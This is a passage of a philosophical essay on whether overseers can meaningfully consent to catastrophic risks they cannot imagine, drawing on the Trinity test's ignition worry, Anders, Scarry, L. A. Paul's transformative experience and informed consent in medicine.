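# Can human overseers meaningfully consent to risks they cannot imagine?

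## What does it mean to consent to a risk nobody can imagine?

Consent is an act by which a person permits what would otherwise wrong them. Philosophers, doctors and lawyers have worked out its conditions mostly for a single patient facing an operation. Overseers are people with the authority to allow, limit or stop an activity that puts others at risk, such as officials, company boards and electorates. They are sometimes asked to accept, for themselves and everybody else, a small chance of a catastrophe unlike anything in history. Whether their agreement counts for much when nobody can imagine the catastrophe depends partly on the theory of consent and partly on facts about the human mind. This problem arose in July 1945, when the United States tested the first nuclear weapon in the New Mexico desert, under the code name Trinity.

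### The Trinity test

In 1942, a handful of physicists, including Edward Teller, met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. Teller asked what it would do to the air. An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei, and the heat might make light nuclei nearby fuse. Air is mostly nitrogen. If fusing nitrogen nuclei released enough energy to make their neighbours fuse, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Teller recalled for Web of Stories that the worry was a bigger explosion "engulfing the whole world".

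J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the laboratory at Los Alamos, took a train to the Midwest to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe stayed behind and did the calculation. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled finding the reaction "incredibly unlikely". He said that by the day of the test he was completely certain it would not happen, and worried only that a component he had helped to design would fail. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, are more cautious. They write that the physicists had good theory but no measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they could not call ignition impossible. Teller wrote in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, when the conclusions rested on longer extrapolations. But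 he was arguing that the next bomb would be safe, which gave him a reason to emphasize the earlier doubt.

The probability usually quoted in this story is unreliable, and perhaps nobody ever calculated it. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck wrote in a Sunday supplement that Compton would go ahead only if the chance of disaster was below three in a million, according to Nautilus. Horgan gives the figure as slightly less than one in three million, and the historian James Hershberg, in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties*, gives it as three in ten million. The last two figures nearly agree, but the first is ten times as high. Bethe thought that Buck had misunderstood Compton, and he denied that there had ever been odds to quote, since ignition was "simply impossible".

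The fullest surviving argument is in a classified report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in 1946, a year after the Trinity test. They compared the rate at which fusion adds energy to the air with the rate at which hot electrons radiate energy away as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) treats Trinity as the one striking precedent for gambling with everything, but he writes as if the report had come before the test.

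The three men chose the more dangerous assumption wherever the physics was uncertain. For instance, they assumed that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts, close to the maximum usable energy. Even so, the loss exceeded the gain at every temperature. The ratio of loss to gain, which they called the safety factor, fell to its lowest value, about 1.6, only near a hundred billion degrees. Bethe (1946) estimated that a bomb heats the surrounding air to about one million degrees.

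They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, and even less reasonable to expect it to spread without limit. But they allowed that air might burn in some less simple way that they had not modelled, and that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still do worldwide harm through shock and radioactive contamination. Because the argument was complicated and the experiments were missing, they called further work "highly desirable". Physicists at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, did that work in the 1950s and found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed. Alexander Zucker, who helped make the measurements, noted that for security reasons nobody told him directly what they were for.

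So the danger was very probably never real, but the way people accepted it is still open to question. A few scientists and soldiers satisfied themselves that the risk was acceptable, and some of them joked about it. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021) describes the physicist Enrico Fermi taking mock bets, hours before the test, on whether it would destroy the world. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, disliked this at first but later decided it had calmed people's nerves.

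Nobody asked anyone else to accept the risk. One contractor had 200 men working on the test site, and nobody told him or them its real purpose. The army had prepared two false press releases in case fallout forced an evacuation, one about an exploding ammunition dump and another that added gas shells. The safety plan advised that no person on the project's staff should "of his own will" take more than 5 roentgens of radiation at one exposure, but the neighbours had no choice about their exposure. Officials tried to map every household in the area but missed the Ratliffs, a couple who lived with their young grandson near a canyon some twenty miles from the tower. Two of the project's doctors found the family the day after the test and decided against moving them for the time being. One of the doctors, Louis Hempelmann, later put the family's dose at 49.4 roentgens over six weeks.

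That was fallout, a hazard the project had planned for. The public heard about ignition only afterwards. Time reported that Bethe had told a Senate committee it seemed "extremely unlikely", and in March 1946 he explained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that existing bombs were safe "by enormous margins". He was right, but nobody had asked the public's permission, and by then it was too late to refuse.

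### What consent does

A doctor who injects a patient without permission commits an assault. With permission, the same needle in the same arm is treatment. Some philosophers call this the moral magic of consent, and because so much hangs on it they do not let every nod of the head count. Medical ethics asks for informed consent, which on the usual account has five elements:

1. Capacity. The person is able to weigh the facts and decide.
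2. Disclosure. Whoever proposes the act tells the person what matters to the decision. (Writers disagree about whether to judge this by what doctors think fit to mention, by what a reasonable patient would want to know, or by what this particular patient would.)
3. Understanding. The person grasps, at least in outline, what the act is and what may come of it, and knows that a yes authorizes it.
4. Voluntariness. Nobody forces or coerces the person.
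5. The act of consent itself, such as a word or a signature.

Not everyone thinks valid consent needs all five, and people have long disagreed about how much a person must understand. "Adequate understanding" means whatever amount is required.

The first failure at Trinity was one of disclosure. The Ratliffs may have been capable of judging a risk, but nobody told them there was one. In principle, that is easy to fix, because someone can go to the ranch and explain the risk. It is harder to make sure that people understand what they are told. A doctor can explain everything in plain words to an intelligent and willing listener, and she may still not know what she is agreeing to.

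It also matters what the yes is a yes to. Someone who agrees to an amputation consents to an outcome: she will wake up without the leg, and she has accepted that. Someone who agrees to a dangerous journey consents only to a risk. Häggström imagines a taxi that reaches a canal just as the bridge begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and he asks the passenger, who has two close relatives beside him, for permission. Suppose the passenger says yes and the car falls short. He did not agree to drown. He agreed to a jump that had one chance in a hundred of drowning him, and all the driver could say in his own defence is that the passenger let him try. (Whether the passenger may say yes for his relatives is a separate difficulty.)

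Consenting to a risk therefore involves understanding at least the outcome and its probability, and a person can understand one without the other. Most people could compare a three-in-a-million chance with the dangers of crossing a road, but they might still have no idea what the outcome would be.

Consenting to one risk also does not mean consenting to a series of them. Häggström makes this point about successive releases of AI models. If each release carried an independent 2% chance of extinction, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%. Someone who had knowingly accepted a 2% risk would have been exposed to a cumulative risk of about 51% without ever being asked about it.

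### Three ways of failing to imagine

Calling a catastrophe unimaginable may mean several things, partly because conceiving of an outcome differs from imagining it. We conceive of an outcome when we have a description of it in mind, and we imagine it when we simulate what it would be like to see it or live through it. The experts at the Trinity test had conceived of the explosion in great detail after two years of calculating it, but having the right numbers had not enabled them to imagine what it would be like. James Conant, a chemist who helped to run American war research, expected a quick, bright flash. When the light filled the sky and stayed there, he immediately thought the atmosphere had caught fire. The physicist Philip Morrison, who had escorted the bomb's plutonium core to the site, watched from ten miles away. Carr reports that what struck him was "not the flash but the blinding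 heat" on his face in the cold morning.

Sometimes nobody has even described the risk. Unawareness means never having thought of an outcome, and so giving it no probability, high or low. Wiescher and Langanke point out that Konopinski and his co-authors left one reaction out of their analysis, in which neutrons from a nuclear explosion turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that lasts for thousands of years. By the 1960s, weapons tests had doubled its share in the atmosphere. The example is mild, and an omission from a report on ignition hardly proves that nobody had thought of the reaction. But anyone who relied on that report in 1946 to learn what a bomb could do to the air would have been unaware of it. Fermi seems to have worried about dangers he could not name. According to a passage from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* that appears in CounterPunch's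 *Trinity Bomb Test* (2025), he "worried whether there were undiscovered phenomena" that might appear in such novel conditions.

Ignition itself was on the list. The physicists could describe it exactly, as a safety factor below one, and could work out which nuclei would react and how fast the energy would leak away. They could therefore conceive of ignition, but it is much less clear that any of them could imagine it. People who try will probably picture a larger ordinary fire, which is a chemical reaction that looks and behaves quite differently from a front of fusing nitrogen. It is also unclear what vantage point to imagine it from, since no onlookers would survive.

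Other catastrophes are easy to picture, but their size is hard to feel. By Carr's figures, the bomb dropped on Hiroshima three weeks after Trinity had killed 64,500 people by the middle of November 1945, and the war as a whole killed about 60 million. A reader who has seen photographs of Hiroshima can form some image of a burned city and be horrified by it. The war killed about 930 times as many people, but it is hard to believe that anyone feels 930 times as much horror at it, or to say what that would be like. A person can picture a catastrophe, quite possibly correctly, without feeling horror in proportion to the number of dead.

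### The sceptical argument

With these pieces in place it is possible to state the argument against consent to unimaginable risks:

1. Consent to a risk is valid only if the person who gives it adequately understands the risk.
2. Adequate understanding of a risk requires imagining the outcomes that it is a risk of.
3. There are catastrophes that nobody can imagine.
4. Therefore nobody can validly consent to the risk of such a catastrophe, and any oversight or democratic mandate that rests on such consent is hollow.

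Premise 1 applies the understanding requirement of medical ethics to public dangers. Premise 3 is a claim about what human minds can do. Premise 2 connects them and is the one a hospital consent form would never mention.

The conclusion follows only if "imagine" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3, and that meaning determines which risks the argument covers. If imagining an outcome only means having thought of it, the argument covers only unawareness and excludes the ignition of the atmosphere, which Teller had thought of in 1942. If it means picturing the outcome, the argument covers ignition too. If it means feeling the outcome in proportion to its size, the argument covers much more, including ordinary large wars, which governments have entered with the approval of voters who had seen what war looks like.

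The sceptic's argument also goes further than the familiar complaint that the army did not tell people about the risks of Trinity. The sceptic thinks telling them would not have been enough. If Groves had taken Bethe's calculations and consent forms from ranch to ranch, the Ratliffs would have been consenting to something they could not imagine, and Groves could not have imagined it any better.

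## Why might a catastrophe be beyond imagining?

The sceptic needs a reason to believe premise 3, that there are catastrophes nobody can imagine. Günther Anders (1902–1992), a German-Jewish philosopher who fled the Nazis in 1933 and later campaigned against nuclear weapons, spent decades developing one. In a 1982 introduction, partly reprinted on the website Aphelis, he recalled that the radio news of the Hiroshima bombing on 6 August 1945 left him in a stupor for years. When he finally managed to write something, in 1952 or 1953, he did little more than confess that he could not picture what people had made. A few days later he decided that this inability was itself the danger, because it made another Hiroshima likely.

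### The Promethean gap

In *The Obsolescence of the Human* (1956), Anders called people's inability to imagine what they make the "Promethean gap", after the Titan who gave people fire in Greek myth. Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, counts four versions of the gap in the book. People make things they cannot imagine, do things whose effects they cannot feel, and know things that leave their conscience untroubled. The fourth gap, between the human body and the machines it has to fit, matters less here. Anders thought that each human faculty has its own capacity, and that the capacity to produce had grown enormously while the others had not grown.

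Anders (1957), in *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, wrote that a person can at best repent the murder of one man and may be able to imagine ten, but that destroying a hundred thousand "causes no difficulties whatsoever". He later explained this by adapting the word "subliminal", which psychologists use for a stimulus too weak to produce a reaction. Anders (2019), in *Tesis para la Era Atómica*, a Spanish edition of theses he wrote for students in Berlin in 1959, calls mass killing "supraliminal", meaning that it is too big to produce a reaction, so nothing in the killer stops him.

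His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What people can produce has no obvious upper limit, and it now includes the destruction of humanity.
2. What they can imagine, feel and answer for does have a limit, and they reach it quickly.
3. Someone who can neither imagine nor feel the effects of an act does not know what he is doing.
4. Imagining and feeling the effects is also what would hold him back.
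5. So the bigger the deed, the less people know what they are doing and the less there is to stop them.

Anders applied this to the people in charge as much as to everyone else, calling them "fundamentally incompetent" through no fault of their own. The philosopher Karl Jaspers thought political and military leaders would understand the danger better than ordinary people, but Anders saw no reason to believe it. He thought the division of labour made things worse, because people who regard the bomb as a matter for politicians and generals also think that fearing it is up to those leaders. If he was right, choosing more qualified overseers would not help.

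The evidence for step 2 is thin. Anders was reporting what he found in his own mind, and the one, the ten and the hundred thousand are illustrations. Psychologists have since run experiments on whether feeling keeps up with the number of victims. Anders also did not think the limit was fixed. He told his readers to widen their imaginations "violently", to have the courage to be afraid, and to keep trying when they failed, because each failure would put them on their guard. That advice is sensible only if the limit can move. Anders therefore supports the sceptic less than he seems to, because he holds that nobody does imagine the catastrophe and that nobody can without great effort, not that nobody ever could.

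In one place Anders went further and wrote that we cannot even conceive of the bomb. He thought any category we put it in would be wrong, because a category makes it one thing among others. It is not a means, for example, since a means serves some end and the bomb would destroy every end along with the world. This argument is clever but hard to accept, because something can be the only one of its kind and still be described. Anders had just described the bomb, quite precisely, as a thing that would destroy all ends, and the physicists had described the ignition of the atmosphere more precisely still.

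Dawsey, who writes for a socialist magazine, objects on political grounds that if the failure to imagine is part of being human, it no longer matters much who owns the factories or gives the orders. Anders had partly anticipated this objection. In a passage that the editor of the *Tesis* quotes from the 1956 book, he wrote that it would be absurd to say most of humanity had wanted or planned the bomb, and that phrases like "the suicide of humanity" give an excellent alibi to the people who did. The Trinity test supports his point, since the Ratliffs' problem was that nobody had warned them.

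### Must feeling keep pace with destruction?

Anders's argument depends mostly on step 3. He made famous the case of Claude Eatherly, an American pilot whose plane supported the Hiroshima mission. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Günther Anders, the Philosopher at the End of the World* (2026), Eatherly's tasks that day differed little from those of earlier flights. Afterwards he felt anguish, tried several times to kill himself, and ended up in an institution. Anders, who began writing to him in 1959, saw him as a man who had not known what he was doing until the feeling came later.

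Eatherly's story is only one case, and it is disputed. The journalist William Bradford Huie argued in 1964 that remorse over Hiroshima did not explain Eatherly's troubles. Even if it did, Eatherly had never seen an atomic explosion before the flight, so he lacked information as well as feeling, and it is hard to tell which lack made the flight seem routine.

A health minister approves a vaccination programme, knowing it will save a million children. She is pleased, but not a million times as pleased as she would be at saving one child, and nobody infers that she does not know what she is doing. If knowledge of an act required feeling in proportion to its effects, no one would ever have understood any large act, good or bad. Anders could fairly answer that he was worried about restraint, and that good deeds do not need it. But that answer gives up step 3, which is about knowledge, and relies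 on step 4, which is about restraint.

Strong feeling can also get in the way of understanding. In *An Interview with Elaine Scarry* (Ablow, 2019), Scarry, a Harvard literary scholar who writes about pain and nuclear weapons, describes how rescue workers cope with the sight of a badly burned person. They use a "rule of nines", which assigns each part of the body a multiple of nine. Rescuers add up the burned parts to judge at once how grave the injury is and whether to start intravenous fluids. Without the rule, Scarry says, sorrow and revulsion may leave them unable to think. Nurses on burn wards develop the same trouble gradually, and some stand a little further from the bed each day or ask for a transfer. A rescuer who uses the rule may feel less than one who freezes, but she probably understands the injury just as well.

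In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom argues that empathy is capricious, plays to narrow prejudices, muddles moral judgement and can even lead to cruelty. He wants people to be compassionate and to reason about what would help. Even on his view, though, people have to care about the victims. Someone who could recite the death toll of a nuclear war without being troubled by it would lack that care.

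A more modest requirement is that the size of the harm should affect what a person decides. Suppose an official would accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing a continent on the same terms as an equal risk of losing a village. Then he has not grasped the risk to the continent, however well he can describe it. If he would demand vastly better terms for the continent, he has grasped something important about that risk, even if he feels much the same about both. Whether people actually decide this way is a question for psychologists, but it seems possible.

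Step 4 holds up better against these objections. A person can know exactly how many people an order will kill and give it anyway, because the number does not move him. Anders wrote, "The more boundless the deeds, the smaller the hindrance", and if feeling does not restrain people from such acts, something else has to.

### Imagining one other person

Anders assumed that most people can imagine one victim, but Scarry doubts even this. In her 1996 essay "The Difficulty of Imagining Other People", she argued that we picture even our friends faintly, and strangers hardly at all. As evidence, she points to how easily people injure one another. In NBC News' *Elaine Scarry*, she borrows Pushkin's image of people who leave the opera weeping for the characters and do not see the cab driver who has been freezing outside while waiting to take them home.

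The evidence does not quite prove the point. A torturer may imagine his victim's pain very well, and may inflict it for that reason. But most of the people who would be involved in a nuclear war are not torturers, and Scarry's explanation is more plausible for them.

In her conversation with Ablow, she gives several more reasons why nuclear injury is especially hard to picture. One is that pain has few words of its own. After a handful of adjectives, people describe it by naming a weapon or a wound, as in "it feels like a knife in the shoulder." They can then picture the weapon without the injury. Most people who try to imagine a nuclear attack see a mushroom cloud, as the bomber's crew did. Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki say they saw no mushroom cloud, because they were underneath it. So someone can picture a nuclear explosion vividly and accurately without picturing what it does to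 the people below.

Stories also tend to make mass catastrophe harder to imagine. Scarry distinguishes narrative compassion, for one person or a few, from statistical compassion, for thousands or millions, and says that people have plenty of practice at the first and almost none at the second. She was dismayed by a suspenseful account of the Nagasaki mission that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published in 2015 for the seventieth anniversary. A typhoon was coming, the fuel pump failed, and the bomb began to arm itself in mid-flight. Readers feared for the crew, even though tens of thousands of people in Nagasaki would have survived the day if the plane had crashed in the Pacific.

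People also discount nuclear war because it lies in the future, and Scarry thinks they confuse what has not happened yet with what is imaginary. If a nuclear attack takes 10,000 steps, she says, 9,999 of them are complete. Somebody has built the warheads, fitted them to missiles and assigned them to cities, and only the order to launch remains.

Scarry argued in 1996 that there are two ways to give strangers the same weight as oneself. One is to imagine them as vividly as oneself, but hardly anyone can keep that up for a whole city, so she does not conclude that everyone should try harder to sympathize. The other is to make oneself count for as little as they do. Bertrand Russell recommended practicing this by swapping the names of the countries in a newspaper report and seeing whether the action still looks justified. Laws can do the same thing permanently and for everyone, whether or not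 anyone feels generous. By Scarry's account, Swiss law requires a fallout shelter for every house, on a principle the Swiss call "equality of survival", so builders need not sympathize with future residents to protect them.

For nuclear weapons she relies on the American Constitution, which gives Congress the power to declare war. She supports Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu's bill to forbid a president to launch a nuclear first strike unless Congress has declared war and authorized the strike. (She also reads the Second Amendment, on the right to bear arms, as spreading authority over the country's weapons among all its citizens, which is much more controversial.) Members of Congress would not imagine burns any better than a president does, but several hundred people would have to hear reasons and agree, which would hinder a strike whatever any of them felt.

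The obvious difficulty is that people with poor imaginations have to pass the law and keep it, so Scarry's proposal depends on enough of them caring at least once. Her other objection to nuclear weapons has nothing to do with imagination. A launch takes minutes and needs very few people, so the public could not consent to it even if everyone understood and imagined the consequences perfectly.

### Becoming a vampire

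The limits on imagination discussed so far come from the number of victims and their distance from us. The American philosopher L. A. Paul found a limit that applies to a single person thinking about her own life. Piper (1991), in *Impartiality, Compassion, and Modal Imagination*, points out that we picture merely possible things all the time, such as a restored 1950 typewriter in place of the computer screen in front of her. Paul makes a narrower claim in *Transformative Experience* (2014), that some experiences are of a kind nobody can simulate without having had one.

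One of her examples is becoming a vampire. Suppose your friends have all done it, and they tell you that it is wonderful and that no human being could understand what it is like. You get one chance to join them and there is no way back. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, a survey of the debate that shares its title with the book, sets out why Paul thinks you cannot choose rationally. On her account a rational person gives each possible outcome a value, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results:

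expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

To choose by expected value, you multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and take the option with the highest total. Part of an outcome's value is what it would be like to live through it, which L. A. Paul calls its subjective value. You find this out by simulating the experience in your head, but you can't simulate being a vampire because you have never been one or anything like one. Suppose a vampire's bite has a 90% chance of turning you into a vampire and otherwise does nothing. If staying human has a value of zero, the expected value of being bitten is 0.9 times v, where v is the value of being a vampire. Since v might be splendid or dreadful, you can't tell whether being bitten is better than staying human.

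That is the epistemic half of the problem: the experience teaches you something you could not have learned in advance. There is a personal half as well. The bite may change what you want, so that the vampire is delighted with a life that now disgusts you, and it is unclear whose preferences should settle the matter. Paul calls an experience transformative when it does both. Her main example from ordinary life is becoming a parent. (Bioethicists have asked whether a patient can give informed consent to a treatment of this kind.)

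Paul's own solution is to choose for the sake of discovery. You can know whether you want to find out what being a vampire is like, even if you cannot know whether you would like it. Villiger reports that few philosophers were convinced. Critics asked why the unknown subjective value, if it can outweigh everything else, could not also outweigh the value of finding out. The proposal is hopeless for catastrophes, because nobody would accept a risk of nuclear war to learn what it is like.

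### Building a new experience out of old ones

Amy Kind, a philosopher who works on imagination, is among those who think Paul underrates it. She argues that we can imagine an unfamiliar experience by adding, removing and altering parts of familiar ones. Someone who has never had a child has probably gone without sleep, looked after a sick relative and been frightened for a person she loved. Together, these experiences give her some basis for imagining parenthood. Villiger notes that most philosophers who argue this way admit that the method may fail for becoming a vampire or seeing red for the first time, because we may have no suitable experiences to build from.

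Catastrophes seem closer to parenthood. People have lived through fires, epidemics, hunger and bombardment, and a nuclear war or a collapse of the food supply would consist largely of these. Imagining a catastrophe from familiar parts can still mislead, since a person may choose the wrong parts, as Conant perhaps did before Trinity.

Another reply is that people who cannot imagine an outcome can ask those who have experienced it. Several philosophers have worked out how a person could use parents' reports to estimate what parenthood would be worth to her. Paul objects that a choice based on other people's reports is not authentic, because it does not come from the chooser's own grasp of what her life would be like. This may be a good reason not to let a survey decide whether to have a child, but it is a poor reason for an official to ignore the testimony of Nagasaki survivors, since the official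 is not trying to be true to herself. Paul restricts her argument to personal choices in which one's own experience is central, and she allows that moral values may be decisive in other choices. Deciding whether to expose a population to a risk is surely one of those other choices.

Studies of affective forecasting provide some evidence on whether transformative experiences are harder to foresee. Psychologists ask people how they will feel after an event, then compare the answers with how they say they feel once it has happened. People are often wrong. Mathony and Messerli (2022) pooled such results and found that people forecast their feelings no worse for transformative events than for familiar ones. Paul's argument requires a difference, because without one transformative experiences pose no special problem.

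The finding counts against Paul, but not decisively. A happiness rating captures little of what an experience is like, and two people might both choose seven out of ten for quite different lives. The event may also have changed the person giving the later rating, so a forecast could prove accurate even if the person's values had shifted in the way that worries Paul. The result could even support her view. If people forecast ordinary events as badly as extraordinary ones, perhaps they have less access to the value of their futures than anyone thought, and the problem is wider than she claimed. Finally, a study like this can include only events that participants survive, because they must complete a second questionnaire afterward.

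### An outcome nobody lives through

That last limit makes it unclear whether Paul's argument applies to extinction. Her argument is about not knowing what an outcome will be like for the person who lives through it, and extinction leaves no such person. The question of whether it applies has at least three parts, with different answers.

One reason a catastrophe might be beyond imagining is that it could include one's own death. Freud wrote in 1915 that nobody can imagine being dead, because anyone who tries is still present as a spectator. But this shows only that being dead is not like anything, so there is nothing to simulate. In Paul's terms, being dead has no subjective value v, so there is no unknown value to discover. If death is bad, it must be because of what the dead person misses.

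The suffering on the way is different, since people would live through it, possibly for months or years. Paul's argument does apply here, at least to horrors that nobody has ever known. But someone deciding whether to become a vampire can't tell whether v is very good or very bad. We already know that starving in a ruined city would be bad, and are unsure only of the exact value of v.

To accept or refuse a risk one seldom needs the exact figure. Suppose a project brings a benefit unless it goes wrong, and the chance that it goes wrong is three in a million, the number that people like to quote about Trinity. By the rule of expected value the project is worth the risk only if the disaster is less than about 333,000 times as bad as the benefit is good. Now let the benefit be the saving of 1,000 lives and the disaster the death of everyone alive, over eight billion people. The disaster is then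 about eight million times as large, counting nothing but deaths, and the answer is no. An overseer can reach it without picturing a single body. (The sum assumes that deaths add up and that someone knows the probability, and it is no help with an outcome that nobody has thought of.)

The loss of the future troubled Anders most. He wrote in the *Tesis* that it is hard to imagine that someone we love no longer exists, but far easier than imagining extinction. When one person dies, we can imagine the gap she leaves because the rest of the world stays in place, whereas extinction removes that world too. He added that the dead would die a second time, since no one would remember them. An essay in The Brooklyn Rail applies the idea to climate change, where the background that people have always taken for granted is the stable climate in which civilization developed.

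Anders is right that this loss is hard to picture. A photograph of an empty street could show a world in which everyone had died or one in which the survivors were somewhere else. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Most people would say that the greater difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because the survivors of the first could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time. Whether or not he was right, he made the point with an argument about numbers and time. People who accept the argument understand something about extinction that no image could have shown them, and people who reject it also have reasons, such as the view that one cannot wrong people who will never exist.

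Premise 3 is therefore true of some parts of a catastrophe and false of others. Nobody can simulate being extinct, because there is no experience to simulate. People can partly simulate the suffering, though not at its full scale. They can think about the lost future but can hardly picture it.

### Giving fear more weight

Hans Jonas worried about the same gap as Anders. *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) argues that we have a duty to imagine the distant effects of technology, and a further duty to make ourselves feel a fitting fear, since a danger to people not yet born will not frighten anyone by itself. Jonas also argued that when forecasts conflict and the stakes are this high, the worse forecast should get more weight. His main reason was that people may gamble with what is their own, and sometimes with part of what belongs to others, but never with the existence of humanity.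 Future people have not agreed to that bet, and nobody could reasonably presume that they would.

Overseers can follow the rule even when they cannot yet imagine the risk. Its main problem is that refusing to act can have bad forecasts too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has raised this objection against strong versions of the precautionary principle, which Jonas's rule resembles. In 1942 the worst forecast about building an atomic bomb was that it would burn the atmosphere, and the worst forecast about not building one was that Hitler would get it first. Jonas could reply that the end of humanity is worse than any defeat, so the physicists should have stopped. But then any forecast of extinction, however unlikely, would outweigh all other forecasts, and Bethe's calculation would have made no difference. To avoid this, Jonas needs to say how plausible a bad forecast must be before it counts,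 and his followers would again have to argue about probabilities.

Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French philosopher who drew on both Jonas and Anders, argued instead in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (roughly, "For an enlightened doomsaying", 2002) that people have the forecasts but do not believe what they know. He said a catastrophe looks impossible until it happens, then looks as if it had always been coming. He therefore advised people to adopt that later view in advance, treating the catastrophe as a fixed part of the future so that its certainty would drive them to prevent it. He liked to retell a parable by Anders in which Noah, tired of warning people who will not listen, puts on mourning clothes and tells the crowd that he is grieving for them because they will die tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to help with the ark, so that the prophecy may turn out false.

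One objection to treating the flood as certain is that the carpenter would then be wasting his time. Dupuy answered that the fixed future should include a small chance of accident, so that people avoid the catastrophe day after day but it still awaits them if their luck fails. Many people think about nuclear deterrence in much the same way. But a small chance of accident is still a probability, and it is not obvious what calling the catastrophe certain adds apart from urgency. That urgency undermines an overseer's consent, because someone who has trained herself to regard the outcome as certain has lost the grasp of its probability that consent to a risk requires.

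## Does valid consent require imagining the outcome?

Most consent forms for major surgery mention a small risk of death, and nobody can imagine being dead. If premise 2 were right that understanding a risk always requires imagining its outcome, patients' signatures would not authorize the surgery, and operating on them would be assault. The sceptic can reply that patients know death from the outside, because they have been to funerals and seen what a death does to a family. That is a fair reply, but it implies that people can understand an outcome by watching it happen to others, without imagining going through it themselves.

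A few bioethicists have nonetheless defended something close to premise 2 for particular treatments, and the sceptic is unlikely to find better arguments elsewhere.

### Surrogates and smokers

In 1989 the philosophers Susan Dodds and Karen Jones argued that a woman who agrees to bear a child for somebody else cannot give fully informed consent to part with it. Nobody can predict how a particular pregnancy will feel, so even a woman who is certain she will not grow attached can find out only by going through it, after she has signed. Terese McFadden, a former surrogate, wrote in 1988 that near the end of her pregnancy she realized she wanted to keep the baby.

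A doctor could tell the woman everything known about surrogacy, including that she cannot foresee her own feelings, and she still could not foresee them. This is irreducible ignorance, which no further information can remove before the event. The doctor has hidden nothing and the woman is capable of deciding, so if her consent is invalid, it is because she lacks understanding.

Dodds and Jones were arguing against contracts, however, and a contract, unlike consent alone, holds the woman to her earlier decision. If she could change her mind after the birth, her ignorance at the start would matter much less, because she would make the final decision knowing what it was like to have borne the child.

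Jacobs (2023), in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, extends the argument to a treatment in which the patient takes a drug such as psilocybin with therapists present. He argues that this can be a transformative experience in L. A. Paul's sense. Patients often report that the boundary between themselves and the world dissolved, and some come away with different priorities. In one trial, participants smoked an average of 18 cigarettes a day and had failed to quit an average of seven times. In later interviews, they often described giving up smoking as one of the least important effects of the treatment.

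Jacobs thinks informed consent both authorizes the treatment and helps the patient choose one that fits what she cares about. If a Jehovah's Witness agrees to an operation without realizing that it involves a blood transfusion, her doctor has not helped her choose by her values, even though she signed the consent form.

A person can authorize something without knowing much about it. Someone might pay $20 to roll a die without knowing how many sides it has, because its owner promises a surprise if it lands on one. She may be foolish, but she has still authorized the roll. Doctors have to meet a higher standard than the die's owner. William Smith and Dominic Sisti have proposed warning patients that they may feel they have lost themselves, or may become more spiritual. Smith and Paul Appelbaum have proposed introducing patients to people who have already had the treatment. Jacobs thinks patients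 prepared in this way generally understand enough to authorize it.

Jacobs does not think patients considering a psychedelic can choose by their values, because they are in the same position as Paul's would-be vampire. A patient who knows the chance of nausea from an ordinary drug can at least make a best guess about whether it is worth taking, but with a psychedelic, he writes, "it is just a guess".

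He still does not oppose the therapy. He argues that nobody can require informed consent if it is impossible, and that doctors already treat unconscious patients in emergencies without it. He would prefer doctors to speak here of something like a "reflective commitment" instead. Egerton (2023), in *Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine*, is more pessimistic about the doctor's position. A doctor who treats the decision as a normal one gives the patient information that she may be unable to act on, while one who treats it as transformative cannot tell whether he is helping her choose well.

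How often psychedelics transform people is uncertain. Neitzke-Spruill, Beit and colleagues (2024), in *A Transformative Trip?*, analysed interviews with 26 people who had attended psychedelic retreats. Twenty reported insights that seemed out of reach without the drug, and 25 reported some change in their identity, values, desires or behaviour. But people who go on a retreat probably hope to change, and these participants were describing themselves. Caporuscio (2026), in *The trip is not the transformation*, cites a study of retreats using ayahuasca, a psychedelic brew, in which friends and relatives did not see the changes that participants reported. She compares the session to an epiphany and argues that any lasting change comes from ordinary decisions made with a clear head in the following weeks, so the person who signed the consent form is still the one deciding, and her consent can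 still count.

### What low regret proves

Daniel Villiger, who also surveyed the debate about Paul, answers the argument from ignorance in two ways. One is a general defence of consent to treatments that nobody can fully imagine, starting with evidence that patients sometimes understand such treatments rather well.

People with body integrity identity disorder feel that a healthy part of their body, often a leg, should not be there, and some want a surgeon to remove it. Most of them rehearse living without it by tying the leg up, using crutches or a wheelchair, and finding out how strangers react. Erich Kasten and a colleague studied 21 people who had had an amputation. None of them regretted it, and they were very happy with their bodies and felt complete, as such patients usually say they hope to. Villiger infers that people with the disorder can understand the operation and often do.

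The sample is small and includes only people whose amputations succeeded. Still, it shows how someone can learn much of what an unfamiliar experience is like by practising parts of it. The practice can't reproduce the permanence of amputation, because the person can untie the leg in the evening.

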